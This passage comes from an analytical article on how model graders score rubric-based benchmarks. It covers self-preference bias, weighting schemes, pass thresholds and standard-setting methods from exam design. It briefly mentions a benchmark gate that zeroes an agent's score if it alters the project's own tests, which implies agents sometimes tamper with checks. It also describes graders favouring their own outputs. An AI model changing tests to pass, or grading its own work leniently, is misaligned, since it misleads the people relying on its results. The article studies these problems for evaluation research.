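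These results are less certain than those from the other two benchmarks because the reference verdicts come from a vote of model graders. If most of the graders make the same mistake, the reference is wrong. Pombal and colleagues found evidence of shared mistakes on the other two benchmarks, among criteria that every generator had failed. The only correct verdict on these criteria is "not met", so graders can agree more than chance predicts only by passing the same failures. Krippendorff's alpha for the largest models of the five families was 0.308 on IFEval and 0.154 on LiveCodeBench.

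Five of the twelve graders also helped set the reference used to assess them. If one of them wrongly passed its own answer and two others agreed, the error was not counted. When the researchers left a grader's own family out of the reference, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67. Most other ratios barely changed.

The reference can also be wrong where a grader is right. No physicians labelled these answers, so when GPT-5 passes a criterion that the panel fails, GPT-5 may be more accurate on the medical question. This problem doesn't arise when a program can check the criterion, such as whether an answer contains commas.

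The choice of comparison models also affects the ratios. Comparing each grader only with unrelated generators of similar quality lowered GPT-5's ratio to 1.38 and raised Gemma 4B's to 1.35. Qwen 235B's fell from 1.12 to 0.95, while Claude Haiku's rose from 0.90 to 1.13. The evidence of self-preference on HealthBench is therefore fairly robust for GPT-5, but for several other graders it depends on the method of measurement.

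### Which criteria are most affected

Pombal and colleagues also used a regression to predict when a grader would miss a failure on HealthBench. It allowed for each grader's leniency and each conversation's difficulty, then estimated how much more a type of criterion raised the odds of a miss when the answer was the grader's own. Five types had a clear effect:

| Type of criterion | Odds of a miss multiplied by | 95% interval |
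|---|---|---|
| Communication | 6.5 | 1.1 to 38 |
| Emergency referrals | 2.2 | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| Global health | 2.1 | 1.1 to 4.1 |
| Complex responses | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Negative criteria | 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.16 |

The effect for negative criteria is small but fits the idea that graders are less inclined to mark down their own work than to give it credit. Communication stands out as a theme, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that it is the worst affected. HealthBench also classifies criteria by the quality they assess, and those that assess communication quality showed no extra self-preference.

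The emergency criteria matter most in practice, because a grader that misses a failure on them may pass unsafe advice. They also require judging how urgent a situation is, which is often harder than verifying a factual claim.

Simple averages suggested that very short and very long criteria were also more affected. The regression showed no effect of length, but it tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed that pattern.

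### Does the format matter?

On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues had nine open models grade the same answers in three other formats: judging all the criteria in one call, giving a single overall estimate of the share met, and choosing the better of two answers. The graders saw the same criteria each time, so only the format changed.

Self-preference was much stronger when graders chose between two answers than when they graded one answer alone. For single answers, it was about the same whether graders gave an overall estimate or separate verdicts, and slightly stronger when they judged one criterion per call instead of all of them at once. The researchers suggest that a narrow question makes it easier for a grader to excuse a failure in its own answer, but they didn't test this. The reduction in self-preference seems to come mainly from removing the rival answer, and splitting up the rubric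 adds little.

A rubric also made little difference in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, where eight newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, graded medical answers. Their average self-preference was 1.22 places in the ranking with a rubric and 1.26 without one. The researchers conclude that rubric design isn't an effective way to control self-preference. That goes too far, because the graders saw all eight answers at once, used a general rubric with five qualities, and didn't have to follow their own rubric scores when ranking.

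The same study found that a model can appear to favour itself in rankings but not in scores. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than outside graders did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. Terra could have scored strictly overall and still favoured its own answers over its rivals'.

A rubric can also make self-preference look larger by spreading scores out. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (Baek, Hur and Kim, 2026) had four models score the same diabetes treatment advice with and without a rubric written for each patient. GLM-5's apparent self-preference was 3.62 points out of 100 without the rubric and 6.40 with it, while Gemma-4's changed sign. But the rubric also widened the gap between better and worse advice by a factor of 1.76 to 5.10, depending on the question. GLM-5's self-preference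 grew by a factor of 1.77, near the bottom of that range, so the wider spread of scores could account for the increase. Some of GLM-5's preference for its own advice may also have been deserved, since that advice had the highest average score across all four graders.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) reports the most encouraging result, with no sign that either of two model families favoured itself. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended exam questions and graded all the answers. Differences between graders accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. The sample was small and included only two families, so the study could easily have missed a slight preference.

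Lin also removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. When graders had the official answer but not the criteria, their agreement hardly changed (an intraclass correlation of 0.888, compared with 0.880 for the full rubric). Without the official answer, the correlation fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4 points out of 100. Having an official answer may therefore matter more than dividing the task into criteria. This could also help explain the results on IFEval and LiveCodeBench, whose criteria are objective but require graders to count the words or trace the code themselves.

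### Panels and disputed criteria

Pombal and colleagues combined the largest models from the five families into a panel that decided each criterion by majority vote. The table gives the ratio for each model's outputs, first with that model as the only grader and then with the panel.

| Model | IFEval: alone | IFEval: panel | LiveCodeBench: alone | LiveCodeBench: panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
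| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 0.97 | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 235B | 1.30 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.78 | 1.29 |

On LiveCodeBench, the panel clearly lowered the ratio for four of the five models. None of the changes on IFEval was statistically significant.

GPT-5's own vote can't alone explain its remaining ratio of 4.18, because a false pass needs three votes out of five, so at least two unrelated graders must have missed the same failures. This is further evidence that GPT-5's mistakes are hard to spot, and that this difficulty accounts for a good part of its original ratio. The panel's ratios of 0.41 for Gemma and 0.48 for Llama likewise suggest that their failures are easy to spot.

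The researchers also looked at 2,497 possible panels to see which properties went with lower self-preference, but they averaged the members' individual self-preference ratios instead of calculating one for each panel's combined verdict. Their finding that more accurate graders tended to have higher ratios doesn't show which panels work best.

Removing criteria on which graders often disagreed also reduced self-preference on IFEval. But these criteria are likely to be the hard ones, which may be the most useful for comparing strong models. Filtering by agreement also keeps any criterion on which all the graders make the same mistake.

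Many benchmarks still use a single grader, even when it is related to the models under test. In the coding benchmark *sudo L7* (2026), the grader comes from the developer of two of the evaluated models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. *sudo L7* argues that self-preference can't have decided the top places because both models rank below the top three Claude models. That argument is fair for the top places, but self-preference could still have inflated the two models' scores and their lead over any models ranked below them.

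The benchmark's validation doesn't show whether grading one criterion at a time removes self-preference. Model graders matched an engineer's verdicts on 85% to 86% of criteria, about as often as a second engineer did (85%). Both engineers had seen the graders' verdict wherever the graders were unanimous, which may have raised these figures. Overall agreement also can't show whether a grader is more lenient with related models. To show that, the researchers would have to report, for each generator, how often the grader passes criteria that the output fails.

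## What does a pass threshold do to rubric scores?

A pass threshold makes results more sensitive to how strict the grader is, because a slightly more lenient grader can move many outputs from fail to pass. The ranking of systems usually changes less, although moving the threshold can reverse it. Both effects depend on how many outputs score near the threshold and on the rule that turns verdicts into a pass.

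### Totals, strict passes, floors and gates

*FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests search agents on 123 financial research tasks with 701 criteria, and finance experts divided 100 points among the criteria of each task. One task asks for Meta's advertising revenue in the United States and Canada as a percentage of all American social media advertising revenue. The rubric gives 20 points for finding the right two sources, 50 for extracting the right figures, 20 for the arithmetic and 10 for reporting the answer, 72.45%. An agent that finds every figure but gets the final division wrong still scores 80. Under a compensatory rule, the points for correct research make up for the wrong answer.

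The benchmark also reports a conjunctive measure, Strict Pass, which is the share of tasks on which an agent meets every criterion. The two measures can rank models differently:

| Model | Weighted score | Strict Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.6% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.9% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 76.8% | 44.7% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 76.6% | 56.9% |

Gemini and GLM had almost the same weighted score, but GLM completed 70 tasks and Gemini only 55. Gemini earned 67% of the points for using proper sources, compared with 81% for GLM. That probably explains much of the gap in completed tasks, since a poor source usually lowers the weighted score only slightly but fails the whole task under Strict Pass.

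The reversal between Opus and Sol is less informative. Sol returned no valid answer on six tasks and Opus on one, and the benchmark counts these as complete failures. If we leave these failures out, Sol leads on both measures, with a weighted score of about 90% against 88% for Opus.

A third rule sets a minimum for both the total and each part. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing a product or planning a trip. Each task has about four parts, and GPT-5.4 scores each part from 1 to 5. The work passes if its weighted total is at least 85% and no part scores below 3. The total is the weighted average divided by 5, so passing requires an average of at least 4.25. Work that scores 4 on every part gets 80% and fails.

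A high pass threshold leaves little room for a poor part, even without a minimum score for each part to stop strong parts from making up for a weak one. With four equally weighted parts scored out of 5, work that scores 2 on one part must score 5 on the other three to reach 85%.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate rule to score 100 programming tasks. Most criteria earn partial credit according to their weights. A few are blockers, and failing one caps the score, for example at 0.60. Some tasks also have gates, which carry no weight but reduce the score to zero if the agent violates them. A typical gate forbids changing the project's own tests.

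- If any gate fails: score = 0
- Otherwise, if a blocker fails: score = the smaller of Σ (weight × criterion score) and the cap
- Otherwise: score = Σ (weight × criterion score)

Over 3,495 runs by seven models, failed blockers capped 7.8% of scores and failed gates reduced 2.3% to zero. Without these rules, Claude Opus 5.5 would gain 3.7 points and GPT-6 Astra 2.9, but the ranking would stay the same. The effect on a single task can be much larger. Vrdoljak and colleagues' clearest example of gates is a task about cancelling queued jobs, on which Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero on every run while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%.

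Vrdoljak and colleagues kept partial credit because an all-or-nothing rule would hide most of the differences between weaker models. Four of the seven models earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, but their partial-credit scores ranged from 32% to 40%.

Programs decide nearly all of these criteria, and those left to a model carry only 0.85% of the weight. A gate that depends on a model grader is riskier, because one wrong verdict can reduce an output's score to zero. Capping the score instead lets a wrongly failed output keep some credit, and if the cap is below the pass threshold, an output must still satisfy the blocker to pass.

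### When does a weight make a criterion mandatory?

In a weighted sum, calling a criterion mandatory has no effect unless its weight is large enough. If the weights add up to 1, an output that misses only one criterion scores 1 minus that criterion's weight. It fails only if

weight of the missed criterion > 1 − pass threshold

At a threshold of 85%, a criterion is mandatory only if it carries more than 15% of the weight. In the Meta task, that threshold would make it mandatory to extract the figures but not to report the correct answer.

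*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) recommends a similar check, which is to calculate the score of an answer that fails an essential requirement but meets all the others. That score can be high even when experts set the weights. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), where agents build financial spreadsheets, finance experts sorted 129 criteria by importance. The weights range from 0.08% for the right file extension to 10.36% for the accuracy of the final calculation. A spreadsheet that fails only the accuracy criterion would still score almost 90%, though a wrong calculation would often make it fail other criteria too.

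Equal weights make the problem worse when a rubric has many minor criteria. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a wrong answer about the capital of France outscores the right one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Overlapping criteria have a similar effect because they reward the same property several times.

A language model can assign the weights directly, but Yang and colleagues found that this hardly helped. Compared with equal weights, direct weighting changed the share of correct choices by −0.9 to +0.8 percentage points on six benchmarks where one of two responses was known to be better. Their method instead has a model compare the criteria two at a time, in both orders, and records a preference only if the two answers match. The more important criterion in each pair should get a fixed multiple of the other's weight. The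 method then calculates weights that fit these ratios (the principal eigenvector of the table of comparisons) and repeats the comparisons if they contradict one another too much.

Suppose a rubric for the question about France has one criterion for the correct answer, one for a heading and one for a friendly closing. If the correct answer counts three times as much as each of the others, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A response with only the correct answer then scores 60%, and a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing scores 40%. If the correct answer counted only twice as much, both responses would score 50%.

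This method beat equal weights on all six benchmarks, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. The gain may be somewhat inflated because Yang and colleagues chose the multiple separately for each benchmark. Using these scores as rewards in reinforcement learning also produced better models than using equally weighted scores. Both uses depend on how responses to the same prompt compare. A pass threshold also depends on the level of each score. Wrong answers that score 40% and 84% both lose to a better response, but only the second is close to passing.

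Weights also can't make one criterion depend on another. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* points out that a plain weighted sum can give false credit when a criterion makes sense only if an earlier one is met. For instance, an agent might correctly add four quarterly figures that it took from the wrong company. Gating the later criterion on the earlier one would remove that credit without failing the whole output.

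Some rubrics also have negative weights. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, reports both the unweighted share of criteria met and a weighted score with penalties. The weighted score can fall below zero so that serious faults remain visible. Allowing negative scores changes averages but not pass rates when the threshold is well above zero, because a plan that scores −20% and one that scores 0% both fail.

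### From a grader's offset to a pass rate

Adding five points to every score has the same effect as lowering the threshold by five points. How many more outputs pass depends on how many scored within five points below it. If a system's scores follow a normal distribution, the pass rate is

pass rate = Φ((mean + offset − threshold) ÷ standard deviation)

Here Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations from its mean. For a system with a mean of 78 and a standard deviation of 10, a grader that is five points more lenient changes the pass rate as follows:

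| Threshold | Original grader | Grader five points more lenient |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 42% | 62% |
| 60 | 96% | 99% |

An offset in the grader's scores changes the pass rate most when the threshold lies near the middle of the scores. The same offset therefore changes a pass rate of 42% much more than one of 96%.

An offset also distorts comparisons between systems' pass rates, although it cancels when we subtract one average score from another. Suppose a second system has a mean of 60 and the same standard deviation. At a threshold of 80, the more lenient grader raises its pass rate only from 2% to 7%, so the gap between the two systems' pass rates grows from 40 percentage points to 55, while the gap between their average scores stays at 18 points.

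*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. Seventeen models acted as customer-support agents in 500 simulated conversations, and five graders assessed the transcripts. To pass, a conversation had to reach an acceptable ending, contain no invented action, pass the automatic checks, and score at least 4 out of 5 both for following the workflow and for respecting the company's limits.

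GPT-5.4's pass rate was 33.8% when GPT-5.5 graded it and 58.6% when Gemma 4 31B did. For following the workflow, GPT-5.5 gave it an average score of 3.25 and Gemma gave it 4.03, on either side of the required 4. Qwen3 1.7B was far below the threshold under both graders, and its pass rate rose only from 1.2% with GPT-5.5 to 3.8% with Gemma.

How strict a grader is on average doesn't fully predict how many outputs it passes. Across all conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a slightly lower average score for following the workflow than GPT-5.5 did (2.33 against 2.35), but it passed more conversations for each of the 17 models. Its workflow scores were more spread out, so more of them probably reached 4, and it was more lenient about the company's limits.

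All five graders ranked the same three models first, second and third but, as with K-Bench, disagreed on what passed. Laskar and colleagues had no human verdicts on these conversations, so they can't say which pass rate is closest to the truth.

### When every criterion must be met

Under a conjunctive rule, small errors on single criteria add up. If a grader wrongly fails a met criterion with probability e, and its errors are independent, an output that truly meets all n criteria passes with probability

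(1 − e)ⁿ

Suppose an output must meet all 12 criteria in a rubric to pass, and a grader's errors are independent. A grader that wrongly fails 3% of the criteria an output meets would pass 69% of flawless outputs, and one that wrongly fails 6% would pass 48%. Their pass rates differ by 21 points, although a study of single verdicts would find them almost equally accurate, at 97% and 94% correct. Longer rubrics lower the pass rate further. With 26 criteria, about the average in ResearchRubrics, even the better grader would pass only 45% of flawless outputs.

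Some graders mostly make the opposite mistake, accepting elements that are missing. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a grader that marked 10.4% of missing elements as present but only 0.1% of present elements as missing. With 12 criteria and independent errors, it would pass 99% of flawless outputs and about 10% of outputs that miss exactly one criterion. Averages can mislead here too, because five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the grader's 85 errors. An output that lacks one of those five elements may be much more likely to pass than one that lacks a different element.

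Grader errors are often correlated, which raises the pass rate of flawless outputs because the same number of errors falls on fewer outputs. In the extreme case, a grader with a 3% error rate that wrongly fails either every criterion of an output or none of them would pass 97% of flawless outputs, compared with 69% if its errors were independent.

The halo effect is one source of correlation, because a poor general impression can lower several verdicts at once. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audited twelve graders scoring essays and found that the parts of the scores its statistical model left unexplained had an average correlation of 0.26 between qualities, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across graders. If a grader's leanings on 12 criteria had this average correlation and were normally distributed, and an output had to meet all 12 to pass, the grader would pass about 76% of flawless outputs at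 a 3% error rate per criterion and about 60% at 6%. These pass rates are only illustrative, because essay scores on a graded scale may behave differently from yes-or-no verdicts.

A change that improves grading in other ways can therefore lower the pass rate. For example, grading each criterion in a separate call is meant to reduce the halo effect, and it should make errors more independent. Unless it also makes errors rarer, the grader will wrongly fail a larger share of flawless outputs on at least one criterion.

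### Moving the threshold can reverse a ranking

A pass rate depends on both the average of a system's scores and how much they vary. Suppose system A has a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 5, while system B has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 15.

| Threshold | A passes | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 84% | 50% |
| 77.5 | 31% | 31% |
| 85 | 2% | 16% |

A is better for someone who needs dependable work of moderate quality, and B for someone who needs excellent work and can discard the rest. Both rankings are right, and even a perfect grader would produce both.

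A threshold inside a single criterion can have a similar effect. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested twelve models on Indian financial regulations, using a grader that accepted numbers within 1% of the reference. Changing only that tolerance in the grader's prompt moved some models several places in the ranking.

### EverydayBench at five thresholds

Huang and colleagues recalculated their results with thresholds from 75% to 95%, keeping the floor at 3. The correlations are Spearman's, over the 19 main configurations, each a model paired with the software that runs it as an agent. The other rows give pass rates.

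| | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 configurations | 53.9% | 44.1% | 31.7% | 18.4% | 7.4% |
| Correlation with the ranking at 85% | 0.974 | 0.979 | 1 | 0.942 | 0.868 |
| Correlation with the ranking by mean score | 0.916 | 0.909 | 0.902 | 0.823 | 0.753 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.7% | 75.3% | 54.5% | 33.8% | 11.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 81.8% | 74.0% | 54.5% | 33.8% | 15.6% |
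| GPT-6 Astra | 74.0% | 67.5% | 49.4% | 33.8% | 10.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol, high effort | 62.3% | 58.4% | 39.0% | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium effort | 71.4% | 55.8% | 28.6% | 15.6% | 7.8% |

(The medium-effort version of GPT-6 Sol isn't one of the 19.)

As the threshold rises, the pass rate for all runs falls from more than half to about one in fourteen, but the ranking changes little up to a threshold of 90%. One of the two leading Claude models is first at every threshold, although Astra ties with both of them at 90%. The ranking is less stable at 95%, where so few runs pass that two configurations complete no tasks.

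Close comparisons are less reliable than the correlations suggest. At 75%, GPT-6 Sol passes seven more tasks with medium reasoning effort than with high effort, but at 85% it passes eight fewer. This is because 33 of its medium-effort runs pass at 75% but not at 85%, compared with 18 of its high-effort runs. Whether the extra effort seems to help therefore depends on the threshold, though some of the difference may be luck because each task was run only once at each effort level.

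The floor makes very little difference at the 85% threshold. Removing it lets five more of the 1,463 runs pass, which raises the pass rate from 31.72% to 32.06%. Raising the floor to 4 lowers the pass rate to 28.78%. In both cases, the ranking correlates with the original at 0.995 or higher.

Some configurations rank very differently by mean score and by pass rate. GPT-6 Sol in the Qwen Code software ranks 17th by mean score but eighth by pass rate. GPT-6 Luna in OpenAI's Codex ranks eighth by mean score and tenth by pass rate. Huang and colleagues explain that pass rates give credit for complete work but none for partial success. Another likely reason for GPT-6 Sol's difference is that a missing or invalid output scores zero, which lowers the mean much more than a near miss does, while either one counts as a single failed task in the pass rate.

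The overall pass rate is 32.30% in the main text, which counts all 23 configurations (572 passes in 1,771 runs). It is 31.72% in the sensitivity analysis, which leaves out four extra versions of GPT-6 Sol with different levels of reasoning effort. Those four passed 108 of their 308 runs (35.1%), so including them raises the overall rate slightly.

The stable ranking shows that the choice of 85% didn't determine which systems ranked near the top. It can't show that the scores are right, because every column uses the same scores from the same grader. If GPT-5.4 favoured one model, it could do so at every threshold. Some correlation is also expected because every run that passes at 90% must pass at 85%, and because the 19 configurations vary widely in quality. The stable ranking also gives no reason to prefer an overall pass rate of 32% to one of 54% or 7%.

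The same table shows that the pass rate depends on the grader's severity. At the 85% threshold, a grader that scored everything five points higher would pass roughly 44% of runs, and one that scored everything five points lower would pass about 18%. Scores differed by more than five points between grading setups in the study. On the same 50 runs, the average score was 50% with the full grading procedure, 67% when the grader had the rubric but no results from automatic checks, and 61% when it had only a general prompt.

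The full procedure checks claims against live web pages, and scores also fell when Huang and colleagues regraded the same set of outputs later. The average dropped from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and to 61.4% after 30. They want the score to reflect whether an answer is still valid, so the drop isn't an error. But it means a pass rate applies only to the date of grading, and a fair comparison of two systems requires grading them at about the same time.

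Huang and colleagues also had two people score 72 parts from 16 tasks. The grader's average weighted kappa with them was 0.628, almost the same as the 0.642 between the two people. The people saw the same results from the automatic checks as the grader did, so this comparison couldn't reveal mistakes in those results. In a separate test that checked 90 claims against their cited pages, kappa was 0.709 between grader and human and 0.810 between the humans.

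These figures suggest that the grader can tell better parts from worse ones, but they don't show how much higher or lower its scores are than human scores on average. An offset of even a quarter of a point on the five-point scale would change the total by five points. The pass rate by human standards would be about 18% if GPT-5.4 scores that much too high, and about 44% if it scores that much too low.

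## What would make a pass threshold meaningful?

A pass threshold is meaningful if its designers can describe the level of performance it stands for and show that outputs above it reach that level. Designers of school and licensing exams have argued since the 1970s about whether any threshold can do this. Their arguments also apply to rubric scores, but model graders add a further problem: the same score can stand for different levels of performance depending on which model gave it.

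### Is every threshold arbitrary?

In the 1970s, Oregon and New Jersey tried to set a minimum level of competence for high-school graduation. Gene Glass, an education researcher at the University of Colorado, thought any choice of level would be arbitrary. In *Standards and Criteria*, Glass (1976) recounts that one measurement expert always required two thirds of the answers to be right because he was a "liberal guy". Another required 70% and a third 90%, and none of them asked how hard the questions would be.

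Small changes to a question can make it much harder. Two items on one reading test measured the same narrow skill, recognising a spoken word spelled with "ir". Among second-graders, 56% picked out "firm" and 88% picked out "girl". A pass mark of eight out of ten would be hard to reach on ten items like "firm" and easy on ten like "girl". Rubrics have the same problem, since two people can write criteria of different difficulty for the same task.

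Glass calls one common method "counting backwards from 100%". The designer starts from the view that everyone should meet the objective, admits that people slip, and then allows for 5% or 20% error. The method doesn't determine how much error to allow.

More formal methods can also disagree. Glass describes an experiment in which eight judges used two methods to set a threshold for a 180-question professional exam. In one, they sorted the questions by relevance and difficulty and estimated how well a barely qualified candidate would do on each group. In the other, they crossed out the wrong answers that such a candidate could reject and assumed a random guess among the remaining answers. The first method put the threshold at 69% and the second at 46%. Glass estimated that 7% of candidates would pass at 69% and 63% at 46%, assuming that the average candidate gets half the questions right.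 The gap in pass rates would be smaller on an easier exam.

Glass published his argument in 1978, and James Popham and Ronald Hambleton replied that a standard can be arbitrary, in the sense of resting on judgment, without being capricious. Cizek (1996), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores*, describes how many specialists then gave up the idea that there was a true threshold to be discovered. They asked instead for a rational procedure that people could follow consistently and explain.

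Glass disagreed with those who argued that having no standards would do more harm than having arbitrary ones. He gave the example of a Florida school district that changed its definition of intellectual disability in 1975. The old rule was an IQ below 75. The new rule was conjunctive, meaning a child had to fall below several cut-offs at once, and nobody had tried it on real data first. Few children met it, so ordinary classes filled with pupils whose teachers had no training or materials for them. The district soon went back to the old rule.

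Whether a pass threshold is needed depends on whether anyone has to make a decision. A company that must either release a system or hold it back is using a threshold even if it never writes one down, so it may as well choose one carefully. A benchmark that only compares models can report average scores instead.

### From a standard to a number

In 1994, Michael Kane, a specialist in test validity, distinguished between a performance standard and a passing score. The standard is the lowest level of performance that is adequate for some purpose, and the passing score is the number that represents it. Choosing the standard is a policy decision, such as how good a financial report must be before an analyst can rely on it. Choosing the passing score involves a factual claim that outputs with that score are about that good, which can be false even if the policy is sensible. In K-Bench, for example,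 an 8 represents work that a scientist would accept with minor edits, but the three graders' 8s can't all represent that standard.

The Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971, is a common way to turn a standard into a numerical threshold. To apply it to a rubric, experts would first agree on what a barely acceptable output looks like. Each expert would then estimate the probability that such an output meets each criterion. An expert's threshold is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by its criterion's weight, and the recommended threshold is the average across experts.

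In this invented example, three experts set a threshold for a rubric worth 10 points:

| Criterion | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Average | Weight × average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| worth 4 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 3.6 |
| worth 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2.1 |
| worth 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| worth 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| **Threshold** | **75%** | **64%** | **71%** | | **70%** |

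Experts often see one another's estimates and then revise their own. In Cizek's worked example, 13 judges rated ten questions twice. Their average threshold rose from 72.6% to 73.8%, and the standard deviation of their individual thresholds fell from 6.9 points to 4.65. Those thresholds still ranged from 63% to 79%. Cizek warns that judges may converge only because one person dominated the discussion.

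If the 13 judges were a random sample of qualified people, the threshold would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, and a new panel would probably choose a similar threshold. But panels are rarely random samples, and judges who have seen each other's ratings aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The experts' 70% also assumes that every verdict is correct. If the true score at the standard is T, and the grader wrongly fails a share m of met criteria and wrongly passes a share f of unmet ones, a barely acceptable output will average

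expected score = T × (1 − m) + (1 − T) × f

A strict grader that wrongly fails 10% of met criteria and wrongly passes 5% of unmet ones would give it 64.5%. A lenient one with rates of 1% and 20% would give it 75.3%. The same standard therefore needs thresholds almost 11 points apart. (The formula assumes that error rates are the same for every criterion, which they rarely are.)

A 1993 report for the National Academy of Education called the method "fundamentally flawed", partly because judges may be unable to form a stable idea of an imaginary borderline student.

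The contrasting groups method avoids this by having experts sort real outputs into acceptable and unacceptable. The threshold is the score at which they accept half of the outputs. If they accept 40% of outputs that score around 65 and 60% of those that score around 75, the threshold is about 70.

Experts can sort outputs into acceptable and unacceptable, and the designers can then set the threshold by comparing the two groups' scores. This seems a better fit for rubric grading because outputs are easy to produce and, if the scores come from the model grader, the threshold already reflects how strictly it grades. The experts shouldn't see the scores while they sort, and the designers have to repeat the comparison if they change the grader. The result also depends on the experts' judgment of what is acceptable, which may vary between experts.

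Accepting half treats wrongly failing a good output as just as bad as wrongly passing a poor one. If the two mistakes have different costs, the designers can choose the threshold that minimises

total cost = α × good outputs failed + β × poor outputs passed

For emergency medical advice, β should be much larger than α, which raises the threshold. Glass objected that people also choose α and β arbitrarily. That is true, but once the designers write the two penalties down, others can at least see and challenge them.

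### What evidence can support a threshold?

Cizek lists several kinds of evidence for a standard, and the testing profession's own guidelines add requirements about error. Applied to rubric scores, they suggest five questions:

- Have the designers described the performance that the threshold stands for?
- Have they recorded how they got from that description to a number?
- Did the people who made the judgments know the subject and understand the method?
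- Would an output near the threshold get the same result if someone graded it again?
- Do outputs above the threshold do better on something outside the rubric?

Whether regrading would change a result needs its own test, because a grader can be consistent over the scale as a whole but unstable near the threshold. Suppose random errors in a grader's scores have a standard deviation of four points. If an output deserves a score 10 points above the threshold, two gradings will give the same result about 99% of the time. If it deserves a score only two points above, they will agree about 57% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The guidelines therefore call for a measure of the error at or near the threshold.

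*Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at ETS, a large testing organisation, argues that generative models need more evidence than older scoring software. The older software combined features that people had designed to match the rubric, while a generative model gives no comparable account of how it reached a score. The paper recommends recording why the model was chosen and how the prompt was developed, and checking whether scores stay the same over time. It also recommends expert review of outputs at every score level, and regular comparisons with human ratings for as long as the model is in use.

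### A pass mark borrowed from law exams

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) takes its pass threshold from the 0-to-18 grading scale that German law schools use. Twelve models wrote solutions to legal cases, including 581 cases from a journal for law students. GPT-5.4-mini scored each solution on ten qualities for a total of up to 100 points, and a table converted the total to a grade on the law school scale. A solution needs a grade of 4 to pass, which takes 50 points.

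A federal ordinance makes 4 the lowest passing grade, and about 30% of candidates fail the first state examination. This threshold has an official source and a long history of use, unlike a round number chosen by a benchmark's designers. But the ordinance only defines the passing grade. Showing that 50 points from GPT-5.4-mini represent the same quality of work as a 4 from a human examiner would require separate evidence.

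Nagl and colleagues tested their grader on 45 solutions, each reviewed by three people who didn't know who or what wrote it. The grader's scores correlated with human grading at 0.76, and kappa was 0.60. These figures suggest that the grader's scores reflect much of what examiners value, but they don't show whether the grader is too strict or too lenient.

The grader's severity matters here because several models score close to 50 on the published cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 51.5 points and passed 50% of them, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 44.6 and passed 26%. The reported margin of error implies that Sonnet's scores have a standard deviation of about 12 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a grader five points stricter or more lenient would change Sonnet's pass rate by around 15 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the 12 models, so it graded its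 own solutions, 46% of which passed.

Human examiners also disagree about where a 4 lies. Nagl and colleagues cite a study in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on the 18-point scale, and only 42% of grades were within a point of the answer's average. An answer that averages 6 could easily fail with the strictest of these graders. Because human examiners apply a range of standards, a benchmark's designers have to state which part of that range they aim to match.

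It is also unclear whether agreement on students' work carries over to models' work. Nagl and colleagues tested six graders on solutions written by people, and two passed a statistical test of whether a model could replace a single human reviewer. Model solutions may fail in other ways. For instance, Nagl and colleagues note that fluent writing can hide a failure to apply the law to the facts.

Even if GPT-5.4-mini's scores matched those of examiners, a pass would mean less for a model than for a student. An exam tests a few skills, and examiners assume that someone who has them also has related skills that the exam doesn't test. That assumption comes from experience with people and may not hold for models. The pass rates are still useful as a rough comparison with student work. A stronger claim would require examiners to grade many model-written solutions that GPT-5.4-mini scored between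 about 40 and 60, to find which of its scores corresponds to their own pass mark.

### Do high scores go with success?

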